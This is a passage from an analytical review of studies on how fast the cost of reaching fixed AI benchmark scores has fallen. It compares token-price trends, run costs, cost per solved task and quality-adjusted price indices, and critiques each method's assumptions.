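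The Gemini 1.5 Pro entry matters more. The table lists the model at $2.19 from May 2024, ten days after GPT-4o launched at $7.50. But Google's *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (2024) announced cuts of 64% for input and 52% for output, effective 1 October. If $2.19 is the price after those cuts, the May price was between $4.60 and $6.10. Moving the $2.19 price to October adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model to the series for GPT-4's MMLU score. The fitted rate of price decline then falls from 16x a year to about 12x, the same as Appenzeller's result for a score of 83.

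### Models that write more tokens

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its token-price analysis because they generate extra tokens. This was reasonable, but it excluded the kind of model that was starting to set records. OpenAI's o1, the company's leading model when Appenzeller wrote, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

Even among models that don't reason at length, some write more tokens than others. Epoch AI checked whether this affected its results on six trends for which it had token counts, and found that evaluation costs had fallen about as fast as token prices. In the trend with the largest gap, evaluation cost fell 200x a year and price per token fell 400x. That factor of two is small compared with a range of 9x to 900x, but large compared with the rates of 5x to 10x that later studies found by measuring the cost of running the whole test.

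The 3:1 weighting of input to output prices may also exaggerate the fall. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, an earlier post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues in the MIT group that later wrote *The Price of Progress*, found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. The weighting therefore favors the price that is falling faster, even though a reasoning model's bill consists mostly of output.

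### Flattening prices at low scores

The longest price series in Epoch AI's data is for models that reach GPT-3's score of 43.9% on MMLU. Over the whole period, the price fell at a fitted rate of about 12x a year, close to Appenzeller's rate, but it had nearly stopped falling by the end.

| Date | Cheapest model that reached 43.9% on MMLU | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 |
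| September 2022 | GPT-3 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 13B | $0.56 |
| December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | $0.20 |
| April 2024 | Llama 2 7B | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | $0.08 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell about 14x a year up to March 2023, about 12x a year over the next 13 months, and roughly 4x a year from April to October 2024. No cheaper model appeared before the data ended in February 2025. Appenzeller's $0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B is lower than the $0.08 in this table because he used one cheap host and Epoch AI took the median of several. MIRI found that hosts' prices for the same model often differ by a factor of ten, so when prices are this low, the choice of host can matter more than several months of falling prices.

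One cent per million tokens may be about the lowest list price. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on teaching knowledge, and the cheapest ones cost one cent per million input tokens in mid-2025. One of them, Liquid AI's LFM-7B, got 62% of the questions right. When Mingdeng Du of Wuhan University collected the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter in March 2026, the lowest was again one cent, also for Liquid AI's models.

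The cheapest models' scores kept rising while their prices stayed flat. On the teaching test, the best score available at around $0.10 per million tokens rose from 50% in April 2024 to 70% that November and 82% in June 2025. A price series for a low threshold would not show any of this improvement. Further price cuts would also save most buyers very little, since Appenzeller calculated that a GPT-3-class model could already process a year of someone's speech, at ten hours a day, for about $2.

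These slow rates fit the 1.7x a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest-scoring models on GPQA Diamond. They also affect any average across thresholds, since a study that includes more low scores or covers a longer period will contain more price series that have already leveled off.

### Prices by market tier

Some token-price studies don't fix a score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 60 launch prices and price cuts from 2020 to 2026 into three market tiers, mainly by input price, and fitted an exponential decline to each. The R² column shows the share of the variation in log prices that the trend accounts for.

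| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Halving time | Yearly factor | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9x | 0.19 |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6x | 0.31 |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2x | 0.03 |

Du compares the first two rates favorably with Moore's law, which he takes as a halving every two years. They are much smaller than Epoch AI's 9x to 900x, but they measure a different change, that in the price of a typical model in each class as better models replace older ones. If the flagships Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5-pro cost the same, for example, the flagship price would show no change, however much better the newer model was.

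Defining tiers by price also hides some of the fall. A model whose price drops from $6 to $4 moves from the flagship tier to the mid tier, so the lower price counts toward the mid tier. Du also classifies GPT-4 inconsistently, listing it as a flagship in his definition but starting his example of falling mid-tier prices with GPT-4 at $30. The flagship trend has an R² of 0.03, so it explains almost none of the variation, and Du concludes that an exponential decline doesn't apply to flagship prices.

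In the same paper, Du calculates that, with quality held constant, the cost fell by 99.3% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, a factor of about 140, or roughly 6x a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on a quality score from 0 to 100 that Du describes as heuristic, but it suggests that most of the difference between Du's tier rates and the fixed-score rates comes from the improving quality of the models in each tier.

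### What newer data changed

Epoch AI's price data end in February 2025, and the series with the fastest declines come almost entirely from 2024. People have continued to cite those rates. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) put the study first on its list and predicted that current AI abilities would soon be very cheap "if these trends hold up".

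The MIT group's earlier post, which used prices from May to July 2025, had already found less dramatic declines. The group sorted models into bands by their MMLU-Pro score and tracked the cheapest in each, rather than setting a minimum score, so a much stronger model's price didn't count in a lower band. Prices of the best models had dropped very steeply around May 2024, as in Epoch AI's data, but the declines were starting to slow. For open-weight models, whose prices should be closer to cost, prices fell 7x to 28x a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8x. Gundlach and colleagues thought competition probably explained much of the 100x to 1,000x declines seen elsewhere.

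The group used the prices that hosts charged in 2025 for both old and new models. By then, an open-weight model from 2023 would have been running on newer hardware, probably for less than at its launch. Using 2025 prices suited the group's aim of isolating improvements in the models and software, but it makes 11.8x a low estimate of the fall in the price that buyers paid.

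## Cost of completing the whole test

Price per token stopped being a fair guide to cost once reasoning models appeared. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) ran ten models on six tests, including the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, less than half as much as GPT-4o. Yet one attempt at an AIME problem cost about seven cents with o1-mini and about one cent with GPT-4o, because o1-mini used many more tokens. The extra working was useful, since o1-mini solved 53% of the problems and GPT-4o only 15%.

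The price per token can also understate how much the cost of reaching a score has fallen. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months, or about 5x a year. Since the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token.

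Run cost avoids both errors because it includes the number of tokens used, but the data are harder to get. Someone has to run the test, record how many tokens each model wrote, and match that to the price that day. Gundlach and colleagues had to combine two sources to do this, and they urge evaluators to publish the cost of each run.

### The price of one correct answer

A run costs the same whether the model's answers are right or wrong. Erol and colleagues priced a correct answer instead, by working out what a buyer would spend on average if the buyer kept trying until the model succeeded. With C for the average cost of one attempt and R for the probability that an attempt is correct, the formula is:

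cost per solved task = C / R

The cost per attempt is divided by R because a model needs 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer. This assumes that attempts are independent, so the first success comes on attempt k with probability R × (1 − R)^(k − 1). A model that costs one cent per attempt and is right one time in five therefore costs five cents per correct answer. A model that costs four cents per attempt and is right nine times in ten is cheaper, at about 4.4 cents per correct answer. If a model never succeeds, its cost per solved task is infinite.

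To get one number for a whole test, the team averaged the cost of the cheapest option for each question. The options were the models and a human expert, so the cost stayed finite even for questions no model could answer. The team assumed the expert was always right and estimated the fee from typical pay and working times, at $58 for a GPQA Diamond question, up to $20 for an AIME problem and up to $12 for a MATH-500 problem.

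Between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of completing the whole test halved every 2.6 months for MATH-500 and every 7.1 months for AIME, equivalent to falling by factors of 24.5 and 3.23 per year, respectively. On GPQA Diamond and the easier tests, the cost dropped sharply with the first models and then leveled off.

These rates have little to do with token prices, because the expert's fee makes up almost all of the cost. With the expert as backup, GPT-4o's average cost per problem on the 2024 AIME was $14.01, which comes from paying the expert $20 for 21 of the 30 problems and adding about a cent per problem for tokens. The figure for o3-mini, which came out in January 2025, was $2.03, from paying the expert for three problems and adding three cents per problem for tokens. If o3-mini's tokens had cost ten times as much, its figure would only have risen to about $2.30. The drop from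 $14 to $2 therefore mostly reflects models solving problems that earlier models couldn't, rather than solving the same problems more cheaply.

The 3.23x is also doubtful as a rate. Going from $14.01 to $2.03 in eight and a half months is a sevenfold fall, or about 15x a year. The gap probably comes from the curve that the team fitted, which has a floor, c:

cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

The halving time applies only to the part of the cost above the floor. A curve with a 7.1-month halving time could drop from $14 to $2 that quickly only if its floor were about minus $7, which is impossible for a cost. The actual decline was probably closer to a straight line than to an exponential, and a formula with an adjustable floor can approximate a straight line by halving slowly toward a negative value.

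The formula works worst on multiple-choice tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 17.9% on GPQA Diamond in these tests, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 46.5%. With the expert as backup, both had the same cost of $18.58 a question, which is the cost of hiring the expert for 41 of the 128 questions in the sample. Each model answered every question eight times, and eight random guesses among four options will include the right one on 90% of questions. The formula then counts the question as solved for a fraction of a cent. That would be right if the buyer could recognise the correct answer for free, but such a buyer would have little need for the model. Lucky guesses matter much less on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999.

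The expert's fee is also a rough estimate. The $58 for GPQA Diamond is based on the $100 an hour that the question writers earned and the 35 minutes that skilled people from other fields needed per question. Experts also get some questions wrong, and at the 81.2% that Stanford HAI uses as the expert score, each correct answer would cost about $71. Using a higher fee changes the level of the series much more than its rate of decline, because it raises the early and late figures by nearly the same proportion.

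The team also ran a small experiment on 16 tasks from Tau-bench, which tests models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. A human agent would cost about $2.06 a task. The cost of the best option fell from $1.22 to $0.73 between May 2024 and the end of January 2025, or about 2x a year. The sample is too small to conclude much, but the slower fall makes sense because the models still failed often and the human was cheap.

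### Comparing models with the same score

Gundlach and colleagues studied how the cost of a run changes over time at a fixed score, without a human comparison. They took token counts and scores from Epoch AI and prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For each model they used the lowest price from any provider and counted each later price change as a new data point. Since Epoch AI often runs a test 8 to 16 times, they divided the tokens by the number of runs.

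GPQA Diamond gave them the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. They also used a set of practice AIME papers and SWE-bench Verified, in which models have to fix real bugs in open-source software. For each test they fitted this equation, with t in years:

ln(run cost) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

β1 captures how much more a better score costs at any one time, and β2 how much the cost of the same score changes in a year. The annual reduction factor is e^(−β2). For GPQA Diamond, β2 is about −1.67, so two models with equal scores a year apart differ in cost by a factor of 5.3.

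That result comes from the models on the price-score frontier. The group dropped every model that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cares only about this test would never choose it. The group then repeated the analysis with all models.

| Test | Models | Annual reduction factor | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 |
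| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8x | 2.1x to 6.8x | 135 |
| AIME practice papers | Frontier | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 |
| AIME practice papers | All | 7.0x | 3.7x to 13.2x | 109 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6x | 0.4x to 6.9x | 21 |

The intervals are wide even for the tests with plenty of data. For SWE-bench Verified, the low end of 0.7x means the cost rises by almost half each year, so these data don't rule out that fixing bugs got no cheaper. The group also had no historical prices for stored text, which makes up much of the cost of SWE-bench runs, so it used current prices.

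Costs fell faster on the frontier than among all models. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers have goals other than scoring well cheaply, such as speed. Part of the gap may also come from how the frontier sample is selected, because it excludes new models that cost more than an older one and score no better. Including those models would make the decline look slower. The frontier rate is right for someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while the rate for all models is closer to the experience of someone who picks a new model for other reasons.

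The equation also assumes that the cost of every score falls at the same rate, which would shift METR's whole spending curve by one factor. The group's results contradict this. When it sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fitted each band separately, the price fell 31x a year for the top band and 1.7x for the bottom one. It found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, because the price dropped suddenly. Open-weight models showed no such drop, so the group suspects that competition between the other sellers caused it. The 5.3x is therefore an average over very different declines, and a sample with more strong models would have given a higher number.

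The group thinks its rates are so far below the 9x to 900x in Epoch AI's 2025 study for three reasons. The group counted the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Its data start in April 2024, so they miss any unusually fast falls in the first year or so after GPT-4. It also had almost ten times as many models per test.

The first reason probably explains less than one might expect, since Epoch AI's own check found that token prices and run costs differed by at most a factor of two, though that check left out reasoning models. The number of models matters more than it seems to. In a series of four to six prices, one cheap model such as Phi 4 can move the rate from 150x to 900x. One model can't easily move the rate that much in a series of 53.

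The starting date is harder to judge because both studies include the steep price falls of mid-2024. The MIT data also cover the next year and a half, when prices fell more slowly.

The MIT study also notes that a lower cost for a fixed score doesn't mean AI is cheaper in general, since the cost of running the best models rose over the same period. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling.

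### Fast at first, then slower

The latest estimate shows run cost falling much faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI co-written with Luke Emberson, estimates that it has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. The report covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, it looks for the cheapest way to reach it at each date, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

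In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that costs fell 7x to 10x a year on the games and 16x to 19x on mathematics. Costs also fell faster on mathematics than on science in the MIT data, where the rate for AIME was about twice that for GPQA Diamond. One possible reason is that developers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easier to train small models on them.

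Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could reach it for about 30 cents a question at the end of January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or over 80x a year, far above the study's average of 13x.

The 75% is probably not the share of questions answered correctly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25%, and the two numbers agree if 75% is the score after removing the benefit of guessing:

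adjusted score = (raw score − 25%) / 75%

Adjusting for guessing turns a raw score of 81.25% into exactly 75%, and GPT-4's 33% into about 11%. The 725-fold fall is for an adjusted score of 75%, so it is not directly comparable with a price series for a raw score of 75%.

Luna's cost also shows why the reasoning setting matters. At its list prices, four hundredths of a cent pays for a question of about 300 tokens and fewer than 300 tokens of output, or roughly 200 words. So Luna reached this score with little or no reasoning. Its higher score on Vals AI's leaderboard took nearly a minute per response, which suggests much longer and more expensive answers. A study that tested Luna only at its best setting would have missed most of the fall in cost.

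The start of the series is less certain. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, which is the release date of o3-mini in Erol and colleagues' price list. Erol and colleagues found that o3-mini got 72% of their GPQA Diamond sample right for about one cent a question. At that date, then, going from a raw score of 72% to 81% raised the price about thirtyfold. If the threshold had been 72%, the price would have fallen about 25-fold to reach Luna's, or 8- to 9-fold a year, unless a model even cheaper than Luna could also reach that score.

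The study found that the cost of reaching a score falls more slowly as time passes. Just after a model first reaches the score, the cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. If the slowdown is steady, the cost drops about 350-fold in the first two years. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the pattern is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks, so it may not hold for all of them.

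This would explain much of the disagreement between studies. A study that follows new records for a few months will measure about 75x, while one that follows old scores will measure about 5x. It also fits the MIT group's score bands on GPQA Diamond, where the top band contained scores that models had only just reached and the bottom band contained scores that GPT-4 had passed in 2023. The MIT data can't separate the effect of a high score from the effect of a recent one, because nearly all the high scores were recent.

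Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early 66% quarterly fall in cost comes from the first seller losing its price premium. If so, the later 32% fall is a better guide to how fast the technology itself gets cheaper, though after two years the cheapest models may also be priced close to the lowest level sellers can afford.

Emberson and Roodman warn, as Epoch AI did in its 2025 study, that developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks. According to Hindustan Times, they don't think this can explain the whole decline in cost.

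### Other technologies

Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a fixed benchmark score has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. "Times faster" seems to refer to log rates. Tom's Hardware notes that lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of 0.14 a year. The log rate for a fixed benchmark score is 2.56 a year, about 18 times as high. The other rates in this table are approximate because they come from dividing 2.56 by the multiples above.

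| Price | Log rate per year | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark score | 2.56 | 13x | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 0.64 | 1.9x | 13 months |
| Computing | 0.43 | 1.5x | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 0.14 | 1.15x | 5 years |
| Electricity | 0.05 | 1.05x | 15 years |

The ranking is probably correct because the gaps are so large. Even the 4.7x annual decline for two-year-old scores is more than twice as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing on a log scale. The exact ratios are much less reliable. As Tom's Hardware points out, the computing series ends in 2001, the electricity series ends in 1973, and the AI series before 2023 is an extrapolation. The averages for the older technologies also include decades of slow, mature years, while commercial language models have existed for about five years.

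Electricity and computing are also imperfect comparisons because they are inputs, which people buy to make something else. A benchmark score is closer to a finished service, like light. Electric light became cheaper faster than electricity did because each generation of bulbs also produced more light per kilowatt-hour. Similarly, the cost of a benchmark score falls both because computing gets cheaper and because models need less of it, so it should fall faster than the price of any one input. Comparing it with the price of computing shows how much the models and the market have added to the gains from hardware, but not that the AI industry is improving six times as fast as the computer industry did.

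### Coding tests and the choice of fitted line

Coding tests, in which a model writes a program and a computer checks whether it works, show costs falling faster than the MIT study found. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks and gives the model five tries at each, with feedback in between. In mid-2025 its maintainers ran nearly every older model still on sale and recorded the cost per task. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, reached the same score for about 0.14 cents, some 430 times less, which is a fall of nearly 60x a year.

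For a more general estimate, the maintainers tracked the cheapest model that reached each score from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points. They scaled each series to start at a cost of 1, sampled it monthly and fitted a single line to the logarithms of all the costs. They did the same for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages that comes with its own cost records.

The estimate depends heavily on how the trend line is fitted. An ordinary regression assumes that all the scatter around the trend is in the costs, while a reversed regression assumes it is all in the dates. Other methods divide the scatter between the two, and the maintainers used one of these for their chosen WeirdML estimate of about two months.

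| Test | Ordinary regression | Scatter in both | Reversed regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML, halving time | 2.37 months | 1.99 months | 1.67 months |
| WeirdML, yearly factor | 33x | 65x | 146x |
| Aider Polyglot, halving time | 2.43 months | 1.41 months | 1.03 months |
| Aider Polyglot, yearly factor | 31x | 365x | about 3,200x |

The halving times for Aider Polyglot look close together, but they correspond to cost declines ranging from 31x to about 3,200x a year. A wider spread means that a steady decline describes the data less well. Dividing the reversed halving time by the ordinary one gives R², the share of the variation that the trend explains, which is about 0.70 for WeirdML and 0.42 for Aider Polyglot. The Aider data cover only about a year and include few small, cheap models, so there is less evidence for estimating the trend.

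The ordinary regression is the easiest to defend because release dates are known exactly and the variation is in the costs. It is also the closest to the method Gundlach and colleagues used. It gives a fall in cost of slightly over 30x a year on both coding tests, which is still about three times the rate on the AIME papers and six times the rate on GPQA Diamond.

The way the maintainers built the series may explain some of the remaining gap. Each series starts when a model first reaches a score, so it includes the steep early months that Roodman and Bye describe. Setting every starting cost to 1 also gives the first model a lot of influence. If an expensive model came out one day before a cheap one with the same score, the series would open with a huge fall that would not appear if both came out on the same day. Monthly readings reduce this effect but don't remove it.

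The maintainers also used mid-2025 prices for all models, as the MIT group did in its earlier post. This makes little difference for companies such as OpenAI, which rarely change the price of an existing model, but some open-weight models may have cost more at launch. Like Epoch AI's 21 series, the eleven score levels aren't independent.

### ARC-AGI-1

The largest fall in the cost of completing a whole test was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% at its highest setting, and Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per task. Fourteen months later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for $0.52 per task.

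A hundred tasks would cost $300,000 at the first price and $52 at the second, about 5,800 times less. The cost per solved task fell slightly more, from about $3,430 to $0.53, because Gemini also failed less often. The score rose by 10.5 points over the same period and can rise by only two more.

A 5,800-fold fall over 14 months is about 1,700x a year, faster than any rate in the studies of other tests. It is a poor guide to the general rate, partly because the $3,000 starting cost is an estimate. OpenAI had not put this version of o3 on sale, so it had no list price. If the true cost was $300, the fall was about 230x a year, and if it was $30,000, about 12,000x. The uncertainty about the starting cost is therefore larger than the difference between most published rates, though the fall is very large in every case.

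The series also starts from about the most expensive point it could have, because OpenAI was trying to set a record and spent whatever that took. Few buyers would have paid $3,000 for the answer to a puzzle, so the fall in price mostly shows how quickly other developers found a cheap way to do what o3 had done. A falling price normally means that existing buyers pay less.

Gemini beat o3's score by a wide margin, so a cheaper model may already have been able to reach o3's 87.5%, in which case the price of that score fell by a factor of more than 5,800. On the other hand, developers had more than a year to train models on similar puzzles, many of which are public. Some of the saving may come from practice at this kind of puzzle, which wouldn't carry over to other reasoning tasks.

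## Price indices that adjust for quality

All the rates so far follow the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score. Economists who measure inflation usually estimate how much the price of everything on sale has changed, after adjusting for changes in quality. Their methods give much lower rates of decline for AI, and the simplest one shows prices barely falling.

### Matched models and hedonic regressions

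Each month, a matched-model index averages the price changes of products that were also on sale the month before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software this way in its consumer price index. A new product has no earlier price to compare with, so it can't affect the index until its second month, even if it is much better than the product it replaces.

Suppose a small market sells two models at a time:

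| Model | Capability | Price in January | Price in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 5 | $8 | no longer on sale |
| C | 6 | not yet on sale | $8 |

Capability here means a score that combines many tests. Suppose $8 buys model B in January and a better model, C, in December. A third model, A, is the only one with a price in both months, and it still costs $2, so a matched-model index shows no change. The index will include C's later price changes, but never the improvement from B to C.

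A hedonic index makes that step count by using the prices themselves to estimate what quality is worth. It fits this equation to every model on sale:

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ

β is the price gradient, or how much the log price rises with each unit of capability among models on sale at the same time. δ has its own value for each month, and the change in δ is the price change at constant quality. It works out as:

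change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

In the example, the average log price is the same in both months because each month has one model at $2 and one at $8. Average capability rises from 4 to 4.5, and the best-fitting β is 0.53. So δ falls by 0.53 × 0.5, or 0.27, which means the price at constant quality falls by 23%.

The index values new capability only at the rate sellers charge for it. If A had cost $8 in both months, β would be zero, and the hedonic index would show no fall either.

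### A capability scale built from benchmark scores

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, calculated both kinds of index for AI in *The Price of Intelligence*. The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2026, and a November revision replaced its main figures and withdrew one claim.

The price data consist of 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026, with input and output prices weighted at the usual 3:1. Most of the price history comes from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis' pages, which contain the site's data in machine-readable form even where the visible table is missing. The quality data are 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, covering 782 models. Only 500 models have both a price and a capability estimate.

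No single benchmark covers all of these models, so Zhu estimated one capability number for each model, θ, from all of its scores together:

logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. GPQA Diamond is the reference, with d = 0 and a = 1, so models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 should score about 50%, 73% and 88% on it. A model tested only on hard mathematics can still be compared with one tested only on MMLU, as long as enough other models have been tested on both.

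Ten "anchor" benchmarks keep the scale consistent over time. To qualify, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later models, and the later scores had to be reasonably spread out. The anchors are MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH level 5, the practice AIME papers, WeirdML, METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) and three older tests of common sense and school science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC). Zhu fitted these ten first and then placed the other 54 benchmarks relative to them, so any flaw in the anchors affects the whole scale.

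Zhu also let the price gradient change over time. Each regression uses a 13-month window of data, from which Zhu keeps only the price change between the last two months. The window then moves forward one month. Chaining these monthly changes gives the index, which starts in January 2025. The moving window mattered because sellers came to charge less for extra capability. If the capability estimates are taken at face value, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

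### Slow on average, in a few large steps

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%, a factor of 1.67.

All of that fall came from better models. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. Based on the price gradient, that improvement is equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year, and subtracting the rise in list prices leaves a fall of 0.51. Computer chips are a precedent. Byrne and colleagues (2018), whom Zhu cites, found that a matched-model index understated the fall in chip prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale.

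Half of the fall in the index came in two months, February and September 2025, and another 14% came in May 2025. In each of those three months, models already on sale changed the log of the index by at most 0.002. GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, accounts for 43% of the September fall, and GPT-4.1 nano accounts for 66% of the May fall. The February fall is harder to interpret because eight of that month's 15 new entries were older models that had only just appeared in the data, so part of it may reflect better coverage. DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese reasoning model, accounts for about a third of the February fall.

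The index fell by 0.81 between January and December 2025, meaning the price more than halved. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. So the yearly rate of 0.51 averages a year of steep falls and seven months with no clear change.

With so few steps, the choice of months matters a lot. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers the rate to 0.43, since the February step drops out. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the main result of Zhu's August preprint. But Zhu took the August prices from live websites and the prices for every earlier month from archived pages. Of July's 295 listings, 286 were missing in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. The 203 models with a price in both months had a median price change of zero. So most of the apparent fall in August probably came from the change of source.

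Before looking at the August movement, Zhu wrote a rule that would have kept the month in. The revision does not follow that rule and gives results both with and without August. This seems right, given how completely the listings changed, but it means the end date was chosen after seeing the data.

Longer periods also give lower rates. A version with seven-month windows, which can start in July 2024, gives 0.31 a year, and a single regression over all the data since February 2024 gives 0.26. Neither rate can be distinguished from zero, which is surprising because the fixed-score studies found some of their steepest falls in 2024. Part of the reason may be that the archive has fewer prices for the early months.

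### Errors in the capability scale

Capability is an estimate, and errors in it can make the index understate improvements. If some models look stronger than they are and others look weaker, the estimated gradient between capability and price is too flat. Zhu dealt with this in three ways.

The method Zhu committed to in advance draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range its scores allow, calculates the index for each draw and combines the results. It produced the 0.51. The draws ignore prices, a known drawback that flattens the gradient to about 61% of its value at the best estimates. Regression calibration instead pulls each uncertain estimate toward the average of the models that entered the market in the same month, and gives 0.75. Treating the estimates as exact gives 0.89. Zhu doesn't claim to know which method is right for these data.

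Contamination is a harder problem, because a model that saw a benchmark's questions in training will do better on that benchmark than its results on other tests would predict. If newer models have seen more of the questions, the benchmark will look unusually easy for them. Zhu tested for this by checking whether models with the same estimated capability scored differently on a benchmark depending on when they were released.

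The planned test compared models released before and after a benchmark's publication. Seven of the ten anchors are so old that almost every model in the data came later, so the test couldn't assess them. A backup test grouped models by year of release and corrected for scores bunching up near 100%. It could check nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC. Contamination would produce this pattern, but Zhu points out that models from different years also differ in other ways.

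The anchors that passed aren't clearly clean either. Zhu's appendix shows that the planned test flagged all three anchors it could check (WeirdML, the practice AIME papers and METR's time horizons). MATH level 5 is the only one of the ten that neither test flagged.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six anchors that the backup test flagged. The new ranking of models was almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means exactly the same order. The rate of price decline still fell sharply in two of the three versions:

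| Treatment of capability | All ten anchors | Yearly factor | Without the six | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 draws per model | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 1.67x | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 1.4x |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 2.1x | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 1.4x |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 2.4x | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 1.5x |

Removing the six benchmarks halved the price gradient but hardly changed the rise in average capability, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations in the bottom row. If contamination had inflated the scores of newer models, removing these benchmarks would probably have made that rise smaller.

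In the three-model example, suppose a second scale puts model A at 0 instead of 3 and leaves B at 5 and C at 6. The order is the same, and average capability still rises by half a unit. But A is much further behind, so the same price gap, from $2 to $8, is spread over more units of capability. The best-fitting β drops from 0.53 to 0.25, and the fall in price at constant quality shrinks from 23% to 12%.

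A price index therefore needs accurate distances between models, and a stable leaderboard is no evidence that they are accurate. A fixed-score study doesn't use these distances because it only checks whether each model reaches the score. But contamination can still push a cheap model over the threshold.

The two scales differ most for the earliest models. In the first 13-month window, the gradient is 1.24 with all ten anchors and 0.27 without the six old ones. In the last window, it is 0.63 and 0.49. The old benchmarks account for most of the gradient in the early period, and many of their scores are hard to check. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

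Contamination may not explain all of the difference in rates. The four remaining anchors mostly test mathematics, coding and computer tasks, so the second scale connects older and newer models through a narrower set of skills, which could account for part of the difference. Zhu also notes that the list of suspect benchmarks came from the same audit, so the lower rates can't confirm that the benchmarks were contaminated.

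Zhu's scale agrees closely with Epoch AI's combined capability index (a rank correlation of 0.93) and less closely with people's preferences on the chatbot-comparison site LMArena (0.70). Zhu considers these easy checks that any reasonable scale would pass. In a harder check against models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73, but it was only 0.10 for chess puzzles. The scale is least precise for the weakest models, because evaluators run fewer tests on them.

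### Other quality-adjusted indices

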